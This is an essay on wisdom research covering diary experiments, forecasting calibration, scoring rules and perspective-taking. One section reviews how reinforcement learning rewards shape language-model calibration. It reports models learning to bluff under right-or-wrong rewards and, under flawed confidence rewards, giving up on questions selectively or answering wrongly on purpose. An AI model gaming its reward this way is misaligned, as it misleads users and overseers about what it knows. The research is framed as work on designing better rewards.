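Grossmann and colleagues ran two experiments, with 555 people in total, to test whether a change of pronoun that helps for a few minutes can become a habit if people repeat it every day.

In the first, 149 Canadian adults, mostly students, agreed to keep an online diary for four weeks. Each day they picked a social event, such as an argument or a celebration, and described what had happened and what they were thinking about it. A computer randomly assigned them to write in either the third person, using their own name, or the first person. They wrote this way only on days when one of the listed events had occurred, so they completed about nine training sessions on average. A week before and a week after the diary, they came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict without any instruction about pronouns, and raters scored these essays on the five themes.

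The second experiment ran online for a week with 406 American and Canadian adults. It added a third group, who kept the diary without any instruction about pronouns. The final test came only a day after the diary ended.

| Experiment | Writing in the diary | Change in score | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Third person | 0.13 | .117 |
| One month | First person | 0.02, not significant | .019 |
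| One week | Third person | 0.31 | .186 |
| One week | First person | 0.16 | .102 |
| One week | No instruction | 0.13 | .089 |

In both experiments, the third-person group improved significantly more than the others. In the month-long experiment, though, the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p = .320). The third-person group seems to have started slightly behind and finished slightly ahead. A group that starts low by chance tends to score higher when retested, which could account for part of its gain.

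At the end of the week-long experiment, the third-person group scored significantly higher than each of the other groups (p = .045 for both comparisons). The other groups also improved, by about half as much. The researchers could not tell whether keeping any sort of diary helps or people do better the second time they take the test, because every group kept a diary. They left out a no-diary group because writing a diary can itself help people gain distance from their experiences.

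Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate, with correlations from .118 to .267. Those figures closely match the changes within the third-person groups. The extra benefit of third-person writing over the alternatives was smaller, with an r of .084 in the month-long experiment and .045 in the week-long one. Squared, these values mean that the instruction accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores. An exercise that takes a few minutes a day might still be worth doing for a benefit of that size, but nobody should expect it to make them much wiser.

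Dropout was a bigger problem in the month-long experiment. The researchers invited 290 people to the first laboratory session, but only 149 went on to the diary, and 120 of those returned for the final session. People willing to write about their quarrels for a month may be unusually ready to learn from them. In the week-long experiment, 382 of the 406 participants took the final test, and the losses were similar in every group.

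After a month, the third-person writers scored higher on showing humility, considering other people's perspectives and searching for a resolution, but not on recognising change or seeking a compromise. After the week-long diary, third-person writers scored higher on all five themes. The uneven result after a month is what one would expect if the skills are separate.

How the training worked also bears on whether it was value-neutral. In the month-long experiment, participants who wrote in the third person came to use words like "we" and "our" more, relative to "I" and "me". This shift statistically accounted for about 14 per cent of their gain, and the link was mainly with the conflict-resolution theme, which the researchers associate with moral aspirations. In a survey a month later, they also reported warmer feelings toward close others during conflicts. The exercise may therefore have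 changed what people wanted from their conflicts as well as how they thought about them, in which case its effect was not neutral. However, these analyses were supplementary, and warmer feelings don't necessarily mean that people's aims changed.

The researchers scored reasoning no later than a week after the diary ended, so nobody knows how long the gains last. They studied personal conflicts, and the habit might not carry over to politics or money. All the participants lived in English-speaking parts of North America. The researchers wrote that an independent team would have to repeat the results before anyone could be confident in them.

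### A year of adversity

Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2022), in *None the wiser*, followed 499 people for a year to test whether hardship makes people wiser without any training, as many people believe. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning*, describes the procedure. Participants described in writing, four times at intervals of about two and a half months, the worst thing that had happened to them in the previous two months. Each time, they then answered questions about how wisely they had reasoned and how far they had stepped back from the event.

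The researchers found no growth in wisdom after any type of adversity, including social conflicts, money troubles and health problems. Wisdom did hold steady in people who tended to step back from events. Dorfman told Kara-Yakoubian that the idea of growth through suffering had sounded to her team "a bit like wishful thinking". She also named two limits of the study. It had no measure of how wise people were before it began, and growth may take longer than a year.

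*Wisdom Reconsidered* appears to use the same 499 people, so it is probably not independent evidence. It reports Smith and colleagues' finding that when people were both more distressed and more self-distanced than usual, they reported more wise reasoning three months later. This can happen without overall growth, since people can rise above their usual level for a while and then fall back. The finding suggests that hardship may help when a person steps back from it, which is what the diary instruction got people to do.

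Comparisons between age groups give conflicting evidence on whether longer experience improves wise reasoning, as the studies listed by Glück and Weststrate show. Brienza and colleagues, for example, found that in most of their samples wise reasoning was lowest among participants aged about 45 and higher among those who were younger or older. Such comparisons also cannot show how any one person changes, because a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old differ in upbringing and schooling as well as in experience. In their systematic review, *Wisdom in time*, Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops come from data collected at a single point in time.

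Nobody has directly compared instruction with experience. The adversity study and the diary experiments used different people and different tests, so together they don't show that instruction works and experience doesn't. The closest thing to a fair comparison is within the month-long diary experiment, where the first-person writers also went through a month of arguments and celebrations and reflected on them in writing, but their scores did not change.

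### Where the feedback came from

The diarists followed an instruction about pronouns. Raters scored their essays for the researchers, but the procedure did not include telling the diarists how well they had reasoned, so they had no such feedback to learn from.

The raters' themes still shaped the result. The researchers chose third-person writing partly because earlier experiments had shown that it raised scores on much the same themes, and they then used the themes to measure whether the diary had worked. They did not use events in the participants' lives, such as whether a friendship survived an argument, to judge improvement.

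This weakens the case for convergence. Suppose one team of psychologists gives higher wisdom scores for compromise and another gives them for standing firm on principle. Each could find an exercise that raises scores on its own measure and report that its participants had grown wiser. The teams could still disagree about what counts as wise, whatever either experiment found.

Some of the themes could be scored partly by outcomes rather than by raters alone. A person who lists the ways a quarrel might end can wait and see whether one of them happens, and someone who guesses what her sister is thinking can ask her. In a supplementary analysis of the month-long experiment, Grossmann and colleagues found that writing in the third person made people more accurate at forecasting how they would feel toward a close person when disagreements arose. But no later event shows how much weight another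 person's wishes deserved, as in the case of the elderly father's independence.

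## Recognising uncertainty, the skill that outcomes can score

Recognising uncertainty is the part of perspectival metacognition that we can check most directly against events. In the diary experiments, raters gave people credit for writing that they might be wrong, whether or not they had much reason for doubt. A weather forecaster faces a harder test. If she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. If it rains on only fifty, she was overconfident, even if she sounded humble.

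Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. It covers only part of intellectual humility, which also includes noticing that there are things one has never thought about. Johnson and colleagues consider calibration much easier to benchmark than the other metacognitive strategies, but narrower, because researchers usually measure it on well-defined laboratory tasks. Researchers can even study confidence in animals. Rats, for example, show greater confidence in a choice by waiting longer for a food reward (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

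### Scores that reward an honest number

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Steyvers and Peters distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, scored 0.778 on a set of multiple-choice questions.

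The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, depends on both. The forecaster states a probability q, and her penalty is (q − a)², where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event really has probability p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She cannot reduce p(1 − p) without better information. The other term is zero only when she reports p. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and about 0.27 for reporting 0.95. Timid forecasts also increase the penalty. If an event has a 90 per cent chance, reporting 60 per cent doubles the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.18.

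Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. The logarithmic score, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The table gives the expected penalties for an event with a 70 per cent chance.

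| Reported chance | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. A teacher who scored pupils this way would train them to exaggerate their confidence.

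Proper scoring makes calibration a strong candidate for a value-neutral skill. An arms dealer and an aid agency may hope for opposite outcomes in a border dispute, but if the chance of war is 70 per cent, both get their best expected score by saying so. This assumes that they are trying to maximise their score. A dealer who could raise his prices by announcing 95 per cent might accept a worse one. He would still want to know that the real figure was 70, so that he could decide how much stock to buy. Almost everyone has a reason to know the right probability, even if some would gain by misreporting it.

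### An hour of training for forecasters

The best-known test of whether people can learn to recognise uncertainty took place in a series of forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored them after the intelligence community confidently and wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing university teams, recruited volunteers to give probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

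The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of no more than an hour. The course explained calibration and common biases, and taught people to begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10 to 12 per cent better than untrained forecasters' in the first two tournaments, and 6 to 7 per cent better in the last two. They were also less overconfident. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that drew on similar past events tended to be more accurate.

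These gains are easier to interpret than the gains from diary-writing because they were measured against events, such as whether Russia tested a missile, and did not depend on raters' judgments about themes. A useless course would have produced no gain.

However, both trained and untrained forecasters could see their scores and rankings, so the experiment measures what an hour of teaching adds to feedback, not the effect of feedback alone. Taking part in an earlier year brought no significant improvement. People who made more forecasts on each question did better, but they chose to do so and may have differed in other ways. The volunteers were also unusual. In the last two years, about 83 per cent were men and two-thirds reported some graduate education. Steyvers and Peters cite other research in which feedback and reflective reasoning reduced people's miscalibration.

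Training is also only one influence on accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks factors associated with successful forecasting, roughly by importance and strength of evidence. Past performance in the same broad domain ranks first, and the one-hour course ranks below intelligence and domain expertise.

### How language models lose their calibration and regain it

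A language model can have thousands of its answers scored, far more than any forecaster can in a career. The scoring method determines whether this feedback improves the model's calibration.

Models first learn to predict text, and developers score those predictions with a version of the logarithmic score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this training should leave a model roughly calibrated. If making all its more confident predictions slightly stronger or weaker would improve the model's score, further training would make that change. The paper reproduces results from GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it produces.

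The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at best. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

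Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because developers train them to give answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that express none.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward so that it also depended on the confidence the model stated with each answer. The model received one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty for its stated confidence, whether or not the answer was right. The expected penalty is lowest when the model states its real chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

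They measured the result by expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a model that always states 90 per cent confidence and is right 53 per cent of the time has an error of 0.37.

A model trained only for right answers had that error on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of an answer. Training with the new reward reduced the error to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent.

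Prompting the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning. Reflection helped both models, but most of the improvement came from the reward.

The point for a right answer is needed to stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that gives an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, and reports that confidence, loses 0.21 on average. It could lose nothing by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, the extra point would not always prevent this. At a 50 per cent chance, an honest answer would score 0.50 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberate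 mistake would score zero.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen in practice. Models trained with badly designed rewards selectively gave up on questions in realistic datasets, while rewards that met the researchers' conditions for honesty and effort resisted the problem.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

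Calibration would be a more impressive skill if it carried over to new subjects. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1-mini and a Llama model. They asked each model every training question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that accuracy rate as its confidence.

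The check against right answers mattered because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. When the researchers left out the check and trained GPT-4.1-mini to report how often its answers agreed with each other, its calibration error on school mathematics was 0.40, compared with 0.06 when they included the check.

The table compares results on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues compare their model with one trained only for right answers, and Steyvers and colleagues compare GPT-4.1-mini before and after the training.

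| Experiment | Questions | Error in comparison model | Error after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA, familiar | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics, familiar | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues | Five unfamiliar sets | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | School mathematics, familiar | 0.75 | 0.06 |
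| Steyvers and colleagues | Law, unfamiliar | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Medicine, unfamiliar | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Common misconceptions, unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Some of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar questions, but much less than you would expect from the results on familiar ones. An error of 0.21 means stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average, which is too much for a patient or a client to rely on. Training made calibration worse on common misconceptions. Damani and colleagues also found that their model sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that could not all be right when the questions were unfamiliar.

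The skill did not carry over well between ways of expressing it either. Steyvers and colleagues had models do two tasks: state a numerical confidence in one answer, and choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Anyone who can state 80 per cent confidence in one answer and 60 per cent in another should be able to choose between the two questions. Yet training on one task did not reliably improve performance on the other. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both brought its error down to 0.15 in law and medicine, but the same training made the Llama model worse at comparing questions.

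The evidence for convergence is good within a subject but weaker beyond it. Different training methods, applied to different models, brought calibration error close to zero on the kinds of questions the models had practised. People and models both start out overconfident and improve with training. But part of what they learn seems to be where they tend to go wrong in a particular subject, so a doctor with accurate confidence in her diagnoses may still be badly overconfident about her investments.

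### Where outcomes stop helping

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been exactly right. Suppose a forecaster gives events an 80 per cent chance when they actually happen 70 per cent of the time. She would need to make about 84 such forecasts before the gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real error from bad luck.

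One-off events can still provide feedback if there are enough of them. Few of the tournament questions were about events that would recur in the same form, but each person answered dozens of them, so researchers could judge people's calibration. It is harder to get feedback on a decision that a person makes only once and that resembles no other decision she faces. The sister who worries about her father's driving will not face that decision 84 times. She could look up accident rates for drivers his age, but she would be relying on other people's experience.

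Forecasters can't learn from outcomes that arrive after their careers have ended. AI Impacts notes that the tournament questions concerned events months to a year ahead. An engineer who gives a sea wall a 20 per cent chance of failing by 2070 will probably be retired or dead by then. Her success with one-year forecasts is some reason to listen to her, but nobody can check whether her skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, and the results from language models give little reason to assume it does.

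Feedback can also go out of date. A mortgage lender might become well calibrated over fifteen years of rising house prices, then find that the market has changed and her record is a poor guide.

In other cases the forecaster cannot list all the possibilities. Ron, the political consultant in the proposal for wise machines, could add "something else" to his list of ways to lose an election and give it a 10 per cent chance. He can score that estimate against election results, but the score would not help him work out what he has left out this time, and a campaign cannot prepare for a threat it has not identified.

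Even when a question has a correct answer, marking responses right or wrong can be too crude. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a biography may contain one false statement or twenty, and that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is. For example, a wrong birthday would count the same as a wrong dose of insulin.

### What a mistake costs

Knowing the chance of being right does not settle whether to answer. Suppose a right answer gains b, a wrong one loses c, and saying "I don't know" gains and loses nothing. Someone with a chance p of being right can expect pb − (1 − p)c from answering. This is more than zero only when

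p > c/(b + c).

In a pub quiz where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, c = b and the threshold is 50 per cent, so a player who is 80 per cent sure should answer. A pharmacist might also be 80 per cent sure that she recognises a loose tablet. If a mistake would be nine times as bad as a right answer would be good, the threshold is 90 per cent, and she should say she doesn't know. The player and the pharmacist may be equally well calibrated, but they should act differently because their mistakes have different consequences.

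Saying nothing can also do harm. If the patient needs treatment immediately and silence would lose 2b, the pharmacist's threshold for answering falls to 70 per cent, and she should give her best answer.

Calibration therefore seems to be neutral in definition and, as with the arms dealer and the aid agency, largely neutral in use. "Appropriate humility" is not, because saying that someone was too ready or too slow to answer means judging how much harm errors do and who bears it. Steyvers and Peters make the related point that people who appear overconfident or underconfident may be making the best reports possible, given the consequences of a confident mistake.

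Developers who train a model to abstain have to make this judgment as well. If they take off one point for every wrong answer, they are training the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, in medicine as well as in trivia. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and penalising mistakes by t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. (The paper gives 2 for 75 per cent, which appears to be a slip.)

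An early attempt to train a single model this way failed. The model behaved much the same whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to a training step that compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If the responses earn only two different rewards, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a nine-point penalty has the same effect as a one-point penalty. If every response earns the same reward, the model learns nothing. A model that always abstained would get stuck for this reason, a danger reflected in the title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).

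He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, so that very large penalties would not dominate training. Their model then followed the instructions. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent.

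It still missed the 90 per cent target, mainly because of obscure facts. A larger model fell short of its targets by only 0.1 percentage points on average when the researchers pooled all the questions, but by about 37 points on a benchmark of little-known facts. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may do better. But a user who asks for 90 per cent reliability is badly misled if she gets far less on the questions she cannot check herself.

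The design is still a good example of separating a skill from a value. The model learns to estimate its chance of being right, and the user decides how much reliability to demand. With a fixed penalty, the developers instead build what He and colleagues call "only one risk preference" into the model.

The separation is incomplete because choosing a scoring rule also involves a judgment about errors. Tan and colleagues proved that any reward scheme meeting their conditions is equivalent, apart from a starting bonus, to a weighted mixture of exams with different thresholds. A perfect learner would report the true probability whatever the weights, but an imperfect one will make errors, and the weights affect which of them it gains most by correcting. In the team's experiments, schemes that penalised overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models, and schemes that penalised underconfidence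 less tended to produce more underconfident ones. The developer of a model that screens X-rays might reasonably prefer one of these faults to the other, but that preference involves a judgment about which is worse for patients.

It is less clear whether calibration is neutral in effect. The experiments measured accuracy and confidence, but not whether the training changed anyone's aims. A person who discovers how often she is wrong might become more patient with people who disagree with her, or might just place better bets.

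Letting users set the threshold also raises the question of when a chatbot should follow their choice, which calibration cannot settle. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child and tells the chatbot to make its best guess, however unsure it is. If the chatbot is perfectly calibrated, a guess made with 60 per cent confidence has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Whether it should give that guess depends on how the parent's wishes weigh against the danger to the child.

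## Taking and balancing other people's viewpoints

A chatbot needs some idea of what a parent wants and what the medicine might do before it can weigh the parent's wishes against the danger to a child. People in conflicts likewise have to work out what everyone involved believes and wants, and then decide how much each person's interests should count. It helps to keep these two tasks separate, because you can check your beliefs about another person by asking her, but you can't learn from her answer how much her wishes should count against someone else's.

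### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether following the common advice to put yourself in someone else's shoes helps people understand others more accurately. The researchers first described tests of this kind to 336 online workers. About two-thirds predicted that people who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would do better than people with no special instructions. The researchers had expected much the same.

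In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or deciding whether a speaker was lying. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or someone they had just met, such as how much a spouse likes bowling or how funny a stranger would find a joke. In each experiment, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to imagine being the other person and let a control group use its own methods.

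Across all 25 experiments, the people who imagined being someone else were slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). A randomly chosen control participant had about a 56 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen perspective-taker.

The instruction had some effect on the perspective-takers. They reported trying harder to see things from the other side, and they did slightly better on a test of whether people can set aside what only they know. In the test, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. Perspective-takers gave a lower probability for the red one, where they knew the violin was but Vicki did not.

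So imagining another viewpoint made people rely less on their own but gave them no new information. Relying less on your own view helps only if the other person's view is different. Married couples tend to have similar opinions, and Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which spouses would have predicted each other better by assuming they agreed about everything.

The last experiment tested a more obvious method, asking the other person. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

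| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had got right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The fall from 4.9 to 4.0 could easily be due to chance, but the average error also grew, from 1.46 to 1.71 scale points, and that difference was statistically significant. Asking their partner helped people a great deal, but even those who had asked about everything missed more than half of the exact ratings, because they had heard the opinions in conversation and still had to turn them into numbers.

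This experiment gives mixed support to the idea that different learners will converge on the skill. The question of what a husband thinks about living in Paris has a right answer, and his wife can get it in a few seconds by asking him. But people who had asked about everything were hardly more confident than people who had guessed, so they didn't seem to notice that their method was much better. Unlike the smuggler with his tide table, a wife can also be wrong about her husband's opinions for ten years without anything correcting her.

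The predictors' learning was also very specific, since those who had asked about half the statements did no better than the control group on the other half. This is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen statements that were largely unrelated to one another, but it suggests that knowing other minds is partly a matter of knowing particular facts about particular people. Lees and Young likewise cite research in which accuracy depends less on a general capacity than on the relationship between the two people. The habit of asking, however, could carry over from one person to the next.

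Asking people what they think also has limits. They often explain their own mental processes poorly and may not be fully candid about sensitive subjects, and a rival in a negotiation has reasons to lie.

These results matter for measuring wisdom because one item on the wise-reasoning questionnaire, "Put myself in the other person's shoes", is almost the same as the instruction that failed to make people more accurate. A high score on that item shows that someone tried to take the other person's perspective, or thinks they did. The problem extends beyond wisdom research. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups*, a review of research on work groups, notes that researchers usually measure how intensely people take perspectives, not what they conclude. In 2020 Lees and Young knew of no study that had compared wisdom scores with accuracy about other minds.

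The proposal for wise machines is mostly consistent with this, since Daphne, the cardiologist in its example, asks her colleague what he knows instead of trying to imagine it.

Johnson and colleagues point out that language models have met many published psychology tasks in their training data, so a model tested on the same skill might answer the question about Vicki's violin from memory. Testers have to change the details of the problem while keeping its structure. They could also have a model predict what real people think and then ask those people, as Eyal and colleagues did with couples. The answers would give developers a feedback signal much like the one they use to train calibration. A model could receive this feedback thousands of times, while a spouse seldom gets it. Johnson and colleagues also warn that machines might overestimate what humans can do, or lack common ground with them,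 such as a shared emotional system. Someone who has never felt shame will probably misjudge an ashamed person if they rely on imagination, but they could still learn a good deal by asking.

### The same knowledge in different hands

Knowing what a person wants helps both her friends and people who hope to take advantage of her. Negotiation is a good place to study this because the two sides share some interests and have others that conflict.

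In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had business students negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. However, the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. They could agree on a lower price if the buyer also offered the seller a job, but they had to discover this themselves.

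In one experiment with 76 pairs of buyers and sellers, the researchers gave buyers one of three instructions. Of the buyers told to concentrate on their own role, 39 per cent reached a deal, compared with 54 per cent of those told to try to understand the seller's feelings and 76 per cent of those told to try to understand the seller's thoughts and interests. Only the difference between 76 and 39 per cent was statistically significant.

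Another experiment used a job negotiation over eight issues. Each side had a private list of the points it would earn for each outcome, and the researchers gave the instructions to the recruiters.

| Instruction to the recruiter | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
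| Understand what the candidate is thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who thought about the candidate's thinking earned more for themselves, and so did the candidates they faced. When recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings, most of the benefit went to the candidate. (The recruiters' own loss, compared with the control group, was not statistically significant.)

These results may seem to conflict with those of Eyal and colleagues, who suggest that perspective-taking might help negotiators by making them more cooperative, without improving their insight. Or it may have led them to ask better questions. The pairs in the petrol-station exercise talked face to face, and Galinsky and colleagues note that a deal depended on the buyer drawing out the seller's plans. The paper's opening story would fit this explanation. During the Cuban missile crisis, the adviser who suggested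 a face-saving offer to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had once lived with Khrushchev, so the adviser didn't have to rely on imagination.

Later research has not always found the same benefits to the negotiator. Cantiani, van Beest and Erle (2025), in *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,446 people. They used a different game, so they tested the general idea rather than repeating the earlier experiments. Three players ran transport companies with 4, 3 and 2 tons of freight, and any group with at least 5 tons could share a large truck and divide a bonus of 9,000 euros. Since any two companies could reach 5 tons, the largest was no more necessary than the smallest. The other two players often left it out because they expected it to demand a bigger share.

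Before the bargaining, the researchers told some of the players with 4 tons to consider the others' perspectives and the rest to concentrate on their own. The first group proposed larger coalitions and offered other players more money, but did not do better economically. The instruction seemed to help only players who actively engaged with it, and those players may have been better negotiators anyway. The result is also harder to interpret because telling the comparison group to focus on themselves could have made their offers meaner.

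Perspective-taking can also make people greedier. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) reported experiments on dividing a scarce resource. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half the participants considered how much would be fair for them to take, while the other half first considered what would be fair for others. Thinking about others made people judge a smaller share to be fair for themselves, but they then took more. Anyone who scored only these fairness judgments would have concluded that the exercise made people more generous.

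The same three researchers explain why in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006). When people compete, considering others' perspectives leads them to expect selfishness, and they act selfishly in response. Eyal and colleagues report that participants in the 2006 experiments who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. Some of the greed may therefore have come from a factual mistake, which people could correct by finding out what their opponents had planned to take.

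A correct view of other people can also cause trouble. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) point out that people who think about their colleagues' work may notice how little those colleagues have done. If a woman who wrote most of a group report is asked to consider what each of the others contributed, she may end up angrier than before, and her anger may be justified.

Jason Pierce and colleagues found that taking a competitor's perspective can make people more willing to act dishonestly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, they asked 70 business students to recall someone they had competed or cooperated with and to imagine negotiating with that person. Some students considered how they would approach the negotiation, and others imagined the other person's tactics. Imagining the other person's tactics made students more willing to use unethical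 tactics themselves when that person was a competitor, but not when it was someone they had cooperated with.

In a second experiment, 233 students went through similar exercises and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams. Two had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Again, perspective-takers who had recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate than those who had recalled a cooperative partner.

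Pierce and colleagues suggest that people cheat to protect themselves from being exploited. That makes sense in a negotiation, but the anagrams had nothing to do with the competitor, so the students had nothing to protect. The instruction may also have contributed to the result, because imagining a rival's tactics is a narrow kind of perspective-taking that draws attention to threats. The students might have reacted differently if they had imagined the rival's worries about his family.

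Perspective-taking is more likely to increase helping when people think about the feelings of someone in difficulty. *Building long-term empathy*, which compares traditional and virtual-reality exercises, reviews research in which imagining how another person feels produced empathy and a desire to help. In some of this research, people who took the perspective of one person with AIDS, or one convicted criminal, reported more positive attitudes toward the whole group. Similarly, on a small scale, candidates in the job negotiation gained most when recruiters thought about how the candidates felt.

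Modelling other minds is therefore neutral in definition, because a researcher can score predictions about people without deciding whose interests matter. It is also close to neutral in use, although the petrol-station deals show that both sides can benefit when one understands the other. Its effects are not neutral, but they vary with the situation and with what people are asked to imagine. The same general exercise can make people more generous or more willing to cheat. It is often hard to tell whether their aims have changed, since someone who takes more because she expects others to be greedy may still want what she wanted before.

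### Three answers from the same facts

Suppose a brother and sister have inherited their mother's house and are considering three plans. The sister could keep the house and pay her brother his share over many years. They could rent out the rooms and divide the income, or they could sell quickly at a low price and split the money. Each of them honestly rates every plan from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Sister | Brother | Total | Worse-off sibling | Gap |
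|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister keeps the house | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Let the rooms | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Sell quickly | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The siblings ask three friends to decide what to do with the house. One wants the largest total benefit and says the sister should keep it. Another wants the best result for whichever sibling does worse and recommends renting out the rooms. The third thinks the siblings should benefit equally and tells them to sell. All three know the same facts and understand both siblings perfectly.

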